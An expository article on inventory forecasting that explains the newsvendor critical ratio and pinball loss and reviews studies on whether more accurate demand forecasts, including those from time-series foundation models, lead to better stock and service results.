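The newsvendor problem is the standard model for finding the best stock level under uncertain demand. A newspaper seller buys copies in the morning, can't restock during the day and can't sell leftovers the next day. Burnetas notes in *Single Period Procurement Under Uncertainty* that milk and seasonal fashion raise the same problem.

Let $h$ be the cost of each unit left over and $b$ the cost of each unit short. With stock $S$, the expected cost is

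$$C(S) = h\,E[\max(S-D,\,0)] + b\,E[\max(D-S,\,0)]$$

Now add one unit. Write $F(S)$ for the probability that demand is at or below $S$.

1. With probability $F(S)$, nobody wants the extra unit, and it costs $h$.
2. With probability $1-F(S)$, a customer wants it, and it saves $b$.
3. The expected cost therefore changes by $h\,F(S) - b\,(1-F(S))$, which equals $(b+h)\,F(S) - b$.
4. That change is negative, so the extra unit is worth having, as long as $F(S)$ is below $b/(b+h)$.

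As $S$ rises, $F(S)$ can only rise, so the seller should keep adding units and stop at the first level where

$$F(S) \ge \frac{b}{b+h}$$

This level is the $b/(b+h)$ quantile of demand. For example, demand stays at or below its 90% quantile with a probability of 90%. Lecture slides from Seoul National University, which use the same unit-by-unit argument, call $b/(b+h)$ the critical ratio.

Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the rule to ornaments that cost $55 and sell for $80. Each missed sale costs $25 and each leftover costs $15, so the critical ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. The probability that demand is at most 5, 6, 7 or 8 is 0.20, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.00, respectively. The shop should stock 7, the smallest quantity whose probability reaches 0.625. Stocking 7 instead of 6 changes the expected cost by 40 × 0.45 − 25, a saving of $7, while stocking 8 instead of 7 adds $5.

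With $h = 1$ and $b = 9$, the critical ratio for the spare part is 0.9. The probability that demand is at or below the stock is 0.6 for any stock below 5 and 1 for a stock of 5, so the best stock is 5. The expected cost is 18 for a stock of 0, 12 for a stock of 2, and 3 for a stock of 5, which reverses the ranking by absolute error.

### How the best level moves with the costs

Keeping $h$ at 1 and changing $b$ shows where the ranking turns over.

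| Cost of a unit short, $b$ | Critical ratio | Cost of stocking 0 | Cost of stocking 2 | Cost of stocking 5 | Best stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | any from 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 80% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 18.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 5 |

The row for $b = 1$ matches the expected absolute errors exactly, because cost equals absolute error when a shortage and a leftover cost the same. A company that picks a model by MASE is therefore choosing as if its shortages and leftovers were equally costly. A stock of 2, the average demand, is never better than both alternatives. It leaves two units on the shelf in most months and is three short in the rest.

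For goods that keep, a shortage usually costs far more than a leftover, because the leftover can be sold the next week. Suppose an item costs $100, earns a margin of $20 and costs 25% of its price per year to hold. With weekly orders, holding a leftover until the next order costs about $0.48, so the critical ratio is 20/20.48, or nearly 98%. This is why a low forecast is so costly in ordinary retail and spare-parts work.

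For perishable goods, even the forecast with the lowest absolute error can be too high. In an example from Georgia Tech, a newspaper costs 70 cents, sells for a dollar and returns 20 cents if unsold. The seller loses 30 cents on each missed sale and 50 cents on each leftover, so they should stock enough to meet all demand on only 37.5% of days (the critical ratio, 0.3/0.8).

The same holds for expensive goods that will soon be obsolete. If a part costs $400, earns a margin of $60 and will be scrap once the last machine of its type retires, the critical ratio for a final order is 60/460, or 13%. If there is a 60% chance of no further demand, the right stock is zero, which is also the forecast that minimizes MASE. For goods like these, forecasting too low is better than forecasting too high, so a blanket policy of forecasting high would waste money.

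### An error measure that matches the decision

A forecaster can measure error in a way that includes the cost ratio. The pinball loss, or quantile loss, does this with one setting, $\tau$, the probability level of the quantile that the company wants:

$$\text{pinball}_\tau(f,d)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(d-f) & \text{if demand } d \text{ is above the forecast } f\\ (1-\tau)\,(f-d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

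At $\tau = 0.9$, the pinball loss for each unit of under-forecasting is nine times the loss for a unit of over-forecasting. The spare-part forecasts of 0, 2 and 5 have expected pinball losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3, one tenth of their stocking costs. In general, the newsvendor cost equals $(b+h)$ times the pinball loss at $\tau = b/(b+h)$, so the two rank forecasts in the same order. At $\tau = 0.5$, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

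Pinball loss is safe to use because a forecaster who reports the true quantile gets the lowest expected loss, as Gneiting explains. Quantile regression fits forecasting models by minimising this loss, and *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) treats the ordering problem as a form of quantile regression. A company can divide the loss by a naive forecast's error, as MASE does with absolute error.

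The company has to fix $\tau$ before it compares models, because their ranking can change with $\tau$. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2021), in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, concluded from the M5 data that different methods suit different quantiles. They also found that fairly simple methods based on past data gave better inventory performance than more elaborate ones.

A model with the best score for its whole forecast distribution can also run short more than others. In the Walmart tests in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, a Poisson-based model had the best overall distribution score of the four individual methods. With a 95% target, its average shortage was 3.58 units, against 1.54 for the method with the worst score. Its cost was still lower, at 129.1 against 139.7, because it held much less stock. Minimizing shortages and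 minimizing cost are separate goals, and pinball loss at the right level measures cost.

High quantiles are also hard to check. Demand should exceed a correct 99% quantile in one month out of a hundred, or about once every eight years. Three years of history for one item provide almost no evidence of whether the forecast is right, so forecasters have to pool data from many items.

### What a single forecast number leaves out

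The newsvendor rule needs the probability of high demand, and neither the median nor the mean supplies it. Kolassa compares two items that both have a median demand of 0 and a mean of 0.4. Demand for one follows the Poisson distribution, and the other has a negative binomial distribution, which allows bigger bursts. Demand above three units is about 34 times as likely for the bursty item. Calculating the quantiles gives the stock each item needs:

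| Critical ratio | Poisson item | Bursty item |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 2 | 5 |

At 99% the bursty item needs more than twice as much stock, but at 80% it needs none, because its demand is zero in just over 80% of periods. A quantile rule can therefore leave shelves empty too. When Chin and colleagues set stock at the 70% quantile of one model's forecasts, the stock level was zero for 60.8% of parts.

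Planners usually fill this gap with safety stock, which can work well when the forecast is of the mean. For the spare part, with its seven-month protection period and 90% target, the order-up-to level is 2 × 7 = 14 units of forecast demand plus 1.28 × 2.45 × √7, or about 8 units, of safety stock, for a total of 22. If the months are independent, 22 units cover seven-month demand with a probability of 90%, as planned.

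The forecast with the lowest MASE is zero, so forecast demand over the seven months is also zero. The errors have the same standard deviation, so the safety stock is still 8 units, which makes the order-up-to level 8. That level has only a 16% chance of covering seven months of demand. Safety stock allows for errors scattered around the forecast, but it can't make up for leaving out average demand altogether.

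Monthly quantile forecasts don't solve the problem on their own, because adding them up overstates the stock needed. The 90% quantile for a single month is 5 units, and seven of those make 35, but the 90% quantile of the seven-month total is only 20. Months of high and low demand partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on how demand in one month relates to demand in the next, which separate monthly forecasts don't show.

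In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, the pretrained type that includes TimesFM, and found that two thirds produce only a single number or a separate distribution for each period. A planner who needs total demand over a lead time can instead forecast that total directly, or use a model that generates complete possible futures and add up the demand in each one. Amazon's original Chronos model generated complete futures, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles for each period because this is faster and more accurate. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also warn that a model trained on the 10% to 90% quantiles is unreliable at the 99% quantile.

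### The costs behind a service target

Many companies say they don't know what a shortage costs, and set a service target instead. Under the newsvendor rule, a target of $\tau$ implies a cost ratio of $b/h = \tau/(1-\tau)$, where $b$ is the cost of a unit short and $h$ is the cost of a unit left over. A target of 80% is right if a unit short costs 4 times as much as a unit left over, 90% if it costs 9 times as much, 95% if 19 times and 99% if 99 times. A company that sets a 95% target and then picks its forecasting model on MASE weights shortages against leftovers 19 to 1 when it sets the stock for an item, but 1 to 1 when it chooses the model for that item.

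The conversion applies to the chance of no shortage in a period. A fill-rate target implies a different ratio. For the skewed demand pattern that averages 2 units, a 95% chance of no shortage takes 4.7 units of stock and implies a ratio of 19 to 1. A 95% fill rate takes only 4.1 units, the 92% quantile, and implies a ratio of about 11 to 1.

Working out the ratio can also show that a target makes little sense. Suppose a company sets a 95% target for everything from washers to pumps, and its holding cost is a fixed share of the purchase price. The target then implies that running out of a $1,000 pump costs a thousand times as much as running out of a $1 washer. If a missing washer stops the same machine as a missing pump, the two shortages cost about the same, and the washer should have a far higher target than the pump.

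## Does a more accurate model usually bring better inventory results?

The spare part with no demand in most months shows that the most accurate forecast can be a poor guide to stock. To see how often this happens, several groups of researchers have each run many models through the same simulated stock system and compared the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by inventory results. The worst models usually come last in both rankings, but the rankings often differ among the better models, which are the ones a company is likely to be choosing between.

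### Two early studies with trade-off curves

In *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System*, Gardner (1990) simulated a military supply system that stocked about 50,000 items. He replayed nine years of daily demand, concentrating on the 5,661 items that accounted for more than 80% of customer requests. Suppliers normally took four to eight quarters to deliver, and about 78% of the items had at least one quarter with no demand.

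Gardner doubted that any measure of average error would persuade managers to change forecasting models, so he compared trade-off curves instead. Each model has its own curve, which plots the stock held, or its cost, against the service achieved. To trace a curve, Gardner varied the cost settings in the stocking rule, which raised or lowered safety stock. For each setting, he recorded the money tied up in stock and the average number of days customers waited for goods on backorder. One model is better than another if customers wait less at every level of investment.

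Most of his models were versions of exponential smoothing, which tracks the current level of demand as a weighted average of past sales, with the most weight on recent ones. If $\ell$ is the current level and $g$ the current growth per quarter, the forecast for $m$ quarters ahead is

$$\hat d_m = \ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^m)\,g$$

With $\phi = 0$, the method is simple smoothing, which forecasts the same demand for every future quarter. With $\phi = 1$, it is a linear trend, in which growth continues forever. Values in between give a damped trend, in which growth fades. Gardner settled on $\phi = 0.6$. For an item growing by 10 units a quarter, the linear trend adds 80 units to the forecast for eight quarters ahead, the damped trend adds just under 15, and simple smoothing adds none.

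In Gardner's simulation, with $420 million invested in stock, customers waited 26 days under the damped trend, 32 days under simple smoothing (the method already in use) and 41 days under the naive forecast. By switching to the damped trend, the managers could instead keep the 32-day wait and hold about $30 million less stock. Gardner put the cost of the simulation at no more than $150,000. Simple smoothing lagged behind trends and sudden jumps in demand, while the linear trend overshot after each jump. Gardner used inventory results to tune the models as well as to choose between them, setting each model's smoothing parameters to give the shortest wait instead of the smallest error.

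He didn't publish an accuracy ranking, so his study can't show whether the two rankings agree. Two decades later, Acar and Gardner (2012) published both rankings in *Forecasting method selection in a global supply chain*. They modelled a manufacturer of lubricants and fuel additives with plants on four continents, and forecast 25 series of monthly demand for the chemicals each plant needed. They fitted three smoothing methods to three years of data and simulated the fourth year day by day, with random shipping delays and machine breakdowns. Five levels of safety stock gave five points on each trade-off curve.

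The table compares the methods at a total supply chain cost of about $115 million a year, which the company's managers considered appropriate. Lateness is the tonnage on backorder multiplied by the days it was late, and MASE is averaged over forecasts for one to six months ahead.

| Method | MASE, all 25 series | MASE, four critical chemicals | Lateness, ton-days | Orders on backorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
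| Damped trend | 1.04 | 1.00 | 118,000 | 6,100 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.95 | 1.06 | 134,000 | 7,600 |
| Linear trend | 1.15 | 1.23 | cost out of reach at reasonable lateness | cost out of reach at reasonable lateness |

Simple smoothing was the most accurate method across all series, but the damped trend method left 1,500 fewer orders waiting, out of about 41,000 that year. Acar and Gardner concluded that average accuracy across all products was unrelated to operational performance.

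Their figures for the four critical chemicals weaken that conclusion. These chemicals made up about three quarters of production, and ranking the three methods by MASE on them gives the same order as the trade-off curves. The average over all 25 series gives a minor chemical at one plant as much weight as a major one. With only three methods, though, the orders would match by chance one time in six.

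Acar and Gardner agreed that weighting errors by their cost makes sense for a warehouse where items barely affect each other, but they thought it much harder in a factory. All four plants ran close to capacity, so a forecast that was too high for one chemical took machine time from others and could cause a shortage of a product whose own forecast was good. Error measures calculated separately for each series can't capture this effect.

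### Eleven methods on 334 monthly series

Petropoulos and colleagues tested many more methods, using 334 series from the M3 forecasting competition, published in 2000. They fitted each method to the first 36 months of a series, forecast the next 12, then moved forward a month and repeated this until the end of the series. They simulated lead times of 1 to 12 months and service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%.

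The study included the naive forecast, simple smoothing, the linear trend (Holt's method) and the damped trend. Holt-Winters adds a seasonal pattern to the linear trend. Theta, which won the original M3 contest, is equivalent to simple smoothing with a steady drift. ETS and AutoARIMA automatically pick a model for each series. ETS chooses from the exponential smoothing family, and AutoARIMA chooses from models that predict demand from its own recent values and forecast errors. MAPA (multiple aggregation prediction algorithm) adds the months up into two-month blocks, quarters and so on up to years, forecasts at each level, and combines the results. The last two methods are plain averages of other methods.

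Inventory variance, the amount by which stock swings around its average, depends directly on accuracy. Under an order-up-to rule, once an order has arrived and customers have taken the lead time's demand, the remaining stock is

$$\text{stock} = \text{safety stock} + \text{forecast lead-time demand} - \text{actual lead-time demand}$$

where a negative figure means customers are waiting. If safety stock is constant, stock swings exactly as much as the error in the lead-time forecast does. Accuracy over the whole lead time therefore determines inventory variance, while MASE scores each month separately.

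The table shows results for the 12-month lead time, with each method's rank in parentheses. Inventory and order variance are multiples of demand variance. The order variance comes from the components that Petropoulos and colleagues published for a 99% target. The last column is their combined score, averaged over all lead times and targets. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | MASE | Inventory variance | Order variance | Combined score |
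|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS and AutoARIMA averaged | 0.827 (1) | 87 (4) | 27 (4) | 0.962 (3) |
| MAPA | 0.832 (2) | 72 (1) | 13 (1) | 0.930 (1) |
| ETS | 0.851 (3) | 97 (6) | 32 (6) | 0.991 (7) |
| Theta | 0.862 (4) | 94 (5) | 31 (5) | 0.952 (2) |
| Simple smoothing | 0.865 (5) | 81 (2) | 25 (3) | 0.976 (4) |
| AutoARIMA | 0.880 (6) | 84 (3) | 24 (2) | 1.004 (8) |
| Damped trend | 0.883 (7) | 97 (7) | 35 (7) | 0.986 (6) |
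| Simple, linear and damped averaged | 0.884 (8) | 100 (8) | 36 (8) | 0.980 (5) |
| Naive | 0.945 (9) | 109 (9) | 90 (11) | 1.819 (11) |
| Holt-Winters | 0.960 (10) | 136 (10) | 50 (9) | 1.183 (10) |
| Linear trend | 0.961 (11) | 153 (11) | 61 (10) | 1.134 (9) |

The combined score brings together the holding cost $C$, the order variance $v$ and the achieved service level $\alpha$, each relative to its average over all eleven methods (marked with a bar):

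$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\left[\left(\frac{C}{\bar C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v}{\bar v}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\bar\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2\right]}$$

Ranking the models by MASE gives much the same order as ranking them by any of the inventory columns. The rank correlation of MASE is 0.83 with inventory variance, 0.79 with order variance and 0.78 with the combined score, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The naive forecast, Holt-Winters and the linear trend take the last three places in every column.

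The order changes more among the higher-ranked methods. ETS drops from third on MASE to seventh on the combined score, and Theta rises from fourth to second. Most of these changes are probably noise, because Petropoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among the top five methods, and none on the combined score among the seven methods between MAPA and the bottom three. MAPA came second on MASE but was significantly better than all the others on the combined score.

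Methods also differ more in the stock they require than in their accuracy. The linear trend's MASE is roughly 15% above MAPA's, but the spread of its lead-time errors is 46% larger (the square root of 153/72), and safety stock is proportional to that spread. When the method extrapolates a trend too far, its forecasts are wrong in the same direction for months, so the errors add up over the lead time.

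The methods differ less on the trade-off curves of holding cost against service. MAPA was among the best methods at short lead times but only average at a 12-month lead time, where AutoARIMA and the average of ETS and AutoARIMA did well. Simple smoothing, Theta and the damped trend performed similarly at every lead time. All methods fell short of their service targets, most of all at a three-month lead time. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute this to lopsided forecast errors, which a safety stock formula based on the normal distribution does not allow for.

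None of these series resembles demand for a slow-moving spare part. Petropoulos and colleagues treated industry-level data as if it were demand for a single item, and only 256 of the 334 series measure sales, shipments or production. Accuracy and inventory results should agree best on series this smooth.

### Why a jumpy forecast makes orders swing

Every month, a planner with an order-up-to rule orders what customers have just taken, plus or minus any change in the target level. With constant safety stock, only a change in the forecast moves the target. If $o_t$ is the order, $d_t$ the latest month's demand and $F_t$ the forecast of total lead-time demand,

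$$o_t = d_t + (F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The spare part with a seven-month protection period and demand of 10 units a month shows the effect. Suppose customers buy 12 units one month and 10 the next.

1. With the naive forecast, the monthly figure rises from 10 to 12, so the forecast for seven months rises by 14. The planner orders 12 + 14 = 26 units.
2. A month later the monthly figure falls back to 10 and the seven-month forecast falls by 14. The order is 10 − 14 = −4 units.
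3. With simple smoothing that gives the latest month a weight of 0.2, the monthly figure rises only to 10.4 and then falls to 10.32. The orders are 14.8 and 9.4 units.

When one month's sales change by two units, the supplier receives an order for 26 units and then a request to take four back. Petropoulos and colleagues' ordering equation allows negative orders, which represent returns. A real planner would order nothing and be left with the surplus.

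Taking the variance of both sides of the equation gives

$$\text{var}(o) = \text{var}(d) + \text{var}(\Delta F) + 2\,\text{cov}(\Delta F, d)$$

where $\Delta F$ is the monthly change in the lead-time forecast. In the M3 data the middle term is by far the largest. At a 12-month lead time, orders under the naive forecast vary 90 times as much as demand, and under MAPA 13 times. Measured as standard deviations, that is about nine and a half times and a little under four times. Orders that vary more than the demand behind them are known as the bullwhip effect, because the swings grow as each company passes them on to its own suppliers.

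MAPA did well on both accuracy and orders because one unusual month has little effect on a quarterly or yearly total. Forecasts from those longer periods make the combined forecast steadier, and in these data they also made it more accurate over the long horizons that matter for lead-time demand. Smoothness alone doesn't make a forecast good. If a planner always forecast ten units a month, orders to the supplier would exactly match customer demand, even if demand had moved far from ten.

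Averaging also appears to make forecasts from newer models more stable. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) compares neural forecasters, including Chronos, with an ensemble of many models on sales data from Walmart and the grocery chain Favorita. The ensemble's forecasts were more stable, with no significant loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain.

How much order swings matter depends on the company. They are expensive for a manufacturer that has to pay overtime one month and leave machines idle the next, and for a buyer whose supplier charges for erratic orders. A shop that buys small quantities from a large wholesaler can ignore them. For that shop, the combined score penalizes the naive forecast too heavily, since much of the forecast's score of 1.819 comes from order variance. The ranking stayed much the same when Petropoulos and colleagues varied the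 weights a thousand times, but they never gave order variance a weight below a fifth.

### Daily sales in shops

For daily sales of individual products, the cost of a shortage decides how closely accuracy and inventory results agree. The seven models that Marik and colleagues tested on Walmart food products make this easy to see, because each order equalled the forecast and each day stood alone. Every unit of forecast error was then either a unit left over or a unit short. If a leftover costs 1 and a shortage costs $b$,

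$$\text{cost} = \text{MAE} + (b-1) \times \text{units short}$$

The costs Marik and colleagues published for different values of $b$ let us calculate the average number of units left over and short per day.

| Model | RMSE | MAE | Units left over | Units short | Cost at $b=2$ | Cost at $b=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.21 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 6.78 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2.26 | 1.29 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.89 | 6.65 |
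| XGBoost | 2.29 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 7.03 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.30 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 7.05 |
| ARIMA | 2.64 | 1.49 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 2.18 | 7.72 |
| Holt-Winters | 2.68 | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 2.16 | 7.56 |
| Naive | 2.91 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 8.29 |

The models rank the same by RMSE and by cost, with two exceptions. At $b = 2$, Holt-Winters costs less than ARIMA despite its higher RMSE. As described earlier, the convolutional network becomes cheaper than the LSTM once a shortage costs about 3.5 times as much as a leftover. In both cases the cheaper model forecasts slightly higher, so it leaves more units over and runs short less.

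The reversals are small, since the two networks' costs never differ by more than 2%. The difference between the networks and the naive forecast is much larger, 16% to 20%. A company that replaced the naive forecast with either network would get almost all of the benefit.

However, this test makes agreement between accuracy and inventory results more likely, because forecast errors lead directly to costs, and it covers only 28 days. Marik and colleagues define a second system, in which a distribution centre supplies the stores. They argue that errors at the centre spread to all the stores, but they publish no cost or service figures for this system.

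A more realistic simulation gave similar results on the role of costs. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) tested several versions of the order-up-to policy on the Walmart data from the M5 competition. It used quantile forecasts from popular methods and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding costs were similar to or higher than the cost of lost sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially with short review periods and lead times and for items with intermittent demand.

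The first finding fits the newsvendor rule, under which absolute error and stocking cost coincide when a shortage and a leftover cost the same. The shape of demand could plausibly explain the others. For the spare part with demand in only 40% of months, the median (which minimises absolute error), the mean (which minimises squared error) and the 90% quantile (the stock level the company needs) are 0, 2 and 5 for one month, but 15, 14 and 20 for seven months. The three are proportionally much closer over seven months, so a model that is good at one is more likely to be good at the others.

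Shortages cost most retailers of nonperishable goods far more than leftover stock does, and these retailers restock often and carry many slow sellers. Theodorou and colleagues found that accuracy was least reliable as a guide to inventory results under these conditions.

### Truck parts

Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, found almost no connection between forecast accuracy and cost for spare parts. They could not publish their industrial partner's records, so they simulated trucks whose parts wear out and fail at random, with seasonal effects and growing fleets. Their 48 scenarios ranged from 5–10 to 50–100 trucks per dealer, and the typical life of a part ranged from about 100 days to two years. Most of the demand was intermittent.

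Seven models were trained on two years of daily demand and then forecast the third year. A standard stocking rule, based on the normal distribution and using the same settings for every part, turned the forecasts into orders. The total cost included holding stock, placing orders, transport, rush orders and a penalty for missing the service target.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | Total cost (hundred thousands) |
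|---|---|---|---|
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| Random Forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 7.5 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 0.66 | 7.8 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 0.73 | 7.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| SVR | 0.50 | 0.64 | 8.4 |

Croston's method, from 1972, forecasts order size and the time between orders separately, then divides the first by the second. SBA and TSB are later variants. Random Forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and SVR (support vector regression) is another machine learning method.

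Among the seven models, forecast error has hardly any relationship to inventory cost. XGBoost and Random Forest have the same MAE and nearly the same RMSE, but XGBoost costs 9% more than Random Forest. Croston's method has the lowest cost, although its MAE is a fifth higher than either of theirs. The rank correlation between MAE and cost across the models is about −0.3. Within single scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averages −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE. These negative correlations mean that less accurate models tend to cost slightly less.

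Random Forest, the most accurate model overall, led to costs only about 1% higher than Croston's method, so a company that chose it for its accuracy would have lost very little. But it would have been a mistake to treat XGBoost as equally good because it had the same MAE. Fukuhara and colleagues give no spread for the cost totals, so it's unclear whether the 1% difference would hold for another set of simulated trucks.

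The models also explained at most 2% of the variation in demand on average (an R² of 0.02), which is hardly better than forecasting the year's average demand every day. When no model can predict much, differences in MAE mostly reflect how high or low each model forecasts on typical days, so a planner can learn little from them about how well a model would protect against a shortage.

Whether a model tends to forecast too high or too low may explain part of the cost ranking. Fukuhara and colleagues tuned the models to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts when most days have no demand. Croston's method tends to forecast slightly too high, and SBA reduces its forecasts to correct this. The correction lowered the MAE from 0.52 to 0.51 but raised the cost by about 5%. Fukuhara and colleagues don't report the bias of individual models. They also tuned Random Forest to minimise MAE, and its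 cost was low, so the choice of MAE can't be the whole explanation.

Using the same stocking rule for every part may also have favored some forecasts over others. The use of simulated data is another reason for doubt, although Chin and colleagues found with real spare parts that an accurate method can lead to poor customer service.

### When a better forecast doesn't change the order

A forecast can affect stock only if it changes an order, and many improvements are too small to do so. Robette (2024), in *Forecasting Fallacy Exposed*, measured how often this happens. He used around 130 sets of forecasts that the M5 competition's organisers released afterwards, made up of the top 50 entries for point forecasts, the top 50 for probability forecasts and about 30 standard benchmarks. He ran them through a simulation with weekly orders, a three-day lead time and an order-up-to policy, which gave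 more than 9.4 million cases, and then compared pairs of forecasts for the same item.

| Effect of the more accurate forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same economic result | 80% |
| Better result | 12.6% |
| Worse result | 7.3% |

Robette measured accuracy by absolute percentage error, but reports similar results for MAE, RMSE and several other measures. When a more accurate forecast changed the inventory result, the change was for the worse more than a third of the time.

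Pack sizes account for much of the 80%. Shops usually can't order single units, so the planner rounds the quantity up to full packs. If an item comes in packs of 12, the shelf is empty and customers will want 14, a forecast of 14 and a forecast of 20 both lead to an order of 24.

- If one forecast leads to a requirement of 20 units and a more accurate one to 16, the planner orders 24 either way. The improvement changes nothing.
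- If the more accurate forecast leads to a requirement of 12, the planner orders 12 and two customers go without. The forecast that was six units too high would have served everyone and left ten units over.

If items come in packs of twelve and two forecasts differ by one unit in the required quantity, only about one order in twelve changes, but it changes by a full pack. The average difference is still one unit, so pack sizes concentrate the effect of better forecasts in a few orders without removing it. Under an order-up-to rule, an extra pack also reduces later orders, so the planner has often just bought it early. The M5 forecasts cover only 28 days, or about four weekly orders per item, so many improvements would have had no chance to change the number of packs ordered. A longer simulation would probably produce fewer cases with no effect.

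The dollar totals favour accuracy more clearly than the counts do. Switching to the more accurate forecast gained $8,376 in some cases and lost $3,251 in others, so a company that always switched would have gained $5,125 overall. The losses cancelled 39% of the gains. (Robette reports about 28%, which is the loss as a share of gains and losses added together.)

The percentages depend on Robette's assumptions, as he stresses. Walmart's data contain no margins, pack sizes or service targets, so he took these from other sources. Many of the forecasts he compared were top entries in the same contest, and similar forecasts will often lead to the same order. A company replacing a poor method could expect more of its orders to change. Robette works for Vekia, a French company that sells supply chain software, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to judge forecasts by their economic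 results. Nobody else appears to have reproduced his figures, though his commercial interest isn't a reason to dismiss them.

He has since used the finding to suggest where planners should focus their effort. According to Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, he and Alexandre Warembourg propose sorting items by "forecast desirability", or how likely a better forecast is to produce business value. Planners would then leave alone the items whose orders would hardly change with a better forecast.

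### Where the two rankings agree

Marik and colleagues, Theodorou and colleagues, and Robette all drew their retail results from the same M5 data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement across three separate datasets would be. The latter two studies modelled the ordering process more fully than Marik and colleagues did.

| Situation | Does the accuracy ranking match the inventory ranking? | Evidence |
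|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a poor method and a good one, with regular demand | Yes, nearly always | Petropoulos and colleagues; Marik and colleagues |
| Choosing among good methods, with regular monthly demand | Roughly, but a few places up or down may be noise | Petropoulos and colleagues |
| A shortage costs about as much as a leftover, or less | Closely | Theodorou and colleagues |
| A shortage costs several times as much as a leftover | Less well, and the best model can change | Theodorou and colleagues; Marik and colleagues |
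| A few products make up most of the volume | Only if the accuracy score gives those products more weight | Acar and Gardner |
| Swings in orders are expensive | Only if the accurate model's forecasts are also steady | Petropoulos and colleagues |
| Intermittent demand and one stocking rule for all items | Hardly at all | Fukuhara and colleagues |
| Packs are large compared with the difference between forecasts | Most improvements have no effect, and some do harm | Robette |

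## When does an accurate model miss its service target?

Fukuhara and colleagues had to simulate their truck parts, and they counted each part's shortages separately. Chin and colleagues used records from a real spare-parts contract, including which parts customers ordered together, and found that forecasting methods with smaller errors tended to result in fewer completed customer orders.

Their study came out in September 2026. The company behind the data keeps fleets of equipment running and pays penalties when it falls short. Its planners forecast with moving averages, in a spreadsheet or in the company's planning software. The 38 methods in the comparison include:

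- three simple averages;
- seven general statistical methods, such as the naive forecast and exponential smoothing;
- five methods for intermittent demand, including Croston's;
- nine machine learning methods, such as LightGBM;
- seven deep neural networks;
- four pretrained foundation models: TimesFM, two sizes of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, and Salesforce's Moirai.

### Thirty-eight methods and one stocking rule

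The comparison had four steps.

1. Each method forecast demand for 3,828 parts from 69 months of history.
2. The order-up-to formula turned each forecast into a stock level, with a six-month lead time, monthly reviews and the same safety factor for every method.
3. A simulation replayed the company's 20,330 orders against that stock and counted the share that went out complete.
4. Chin and colleagues ranked the methods once by MASE and once by complete orders, and correlated the two rankings.

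Each simulation began with the full order-up-to level on the shelf. The part in the first section with a level of 84 units, for example, started with all 84 instead of the about 24 it would normally have after a delivery. This made demand easier to meet than usual in the early months.

With the safety factor set for 80% service, the rank correlation between accuracy and complete orders was −0.555 (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26). It stayed between −0.61 and −0.48 for every service setting from 70% to 95%. Because several of the 38 methods are near-copies of each other, Chin and colleagues also recalculated the correlation with one method from each of eight classes. The result was −0.88, though this is based on only eight points.

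The study's version of MASE penalizes high forecasts, because it uses the raw error in units whenever the benchmark forecast is exact. That happens when a part has no demand in the three months before the test or in the six months after. Forecasting half a unit a month for such a part would score 3, enough to outweigh good results on several other parts. This probably explains some of the very poor MASE scores of Croston-type methods. But it can't explain everything, because TimesFM, which came first on pooled errors, also forecasts low.

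### Stock held and orders completed

The table lists eleven of the methods by the stock they held, as a multiple of the naive forecast's stock. Bias is the average over-forecast per part, in units over twelve months, from a separate sample of 500 parts. The last column shows the share of the 41 equipment fleets with at least 80% of their orders completed, against a target of 80% of fleets.

| Method | MASE | Bias | Stock | Complete orders | Fleets served |
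|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1.04 | −8.3 | 0.37 | 54% | 2% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | – | 0.54 | 57% | 2% |
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | – | 0.96 | 56% | 12% |
| Naive | 1.15 | – | 1.00 | 63% | 15% |
| LightGBM | – | +5.3 | 1.16 | 77% | 51% |
| TSB | 1.51 | +4.5 | 1.22 | 79% | 56% |
| SBA | – | +7.3 | 1.36 | 85% | 80% |
| Moirai | 3.32 | +8.8 | 1.38 | 72% | 54% |
| Croston | 3.38 | +8.9 | 1.42 | 86% | 88% |
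| Hybrid of several methods | 3.52 | – | 1.47 | 90% | 90% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | +8.5 | 1.49 | 91% | 93% |

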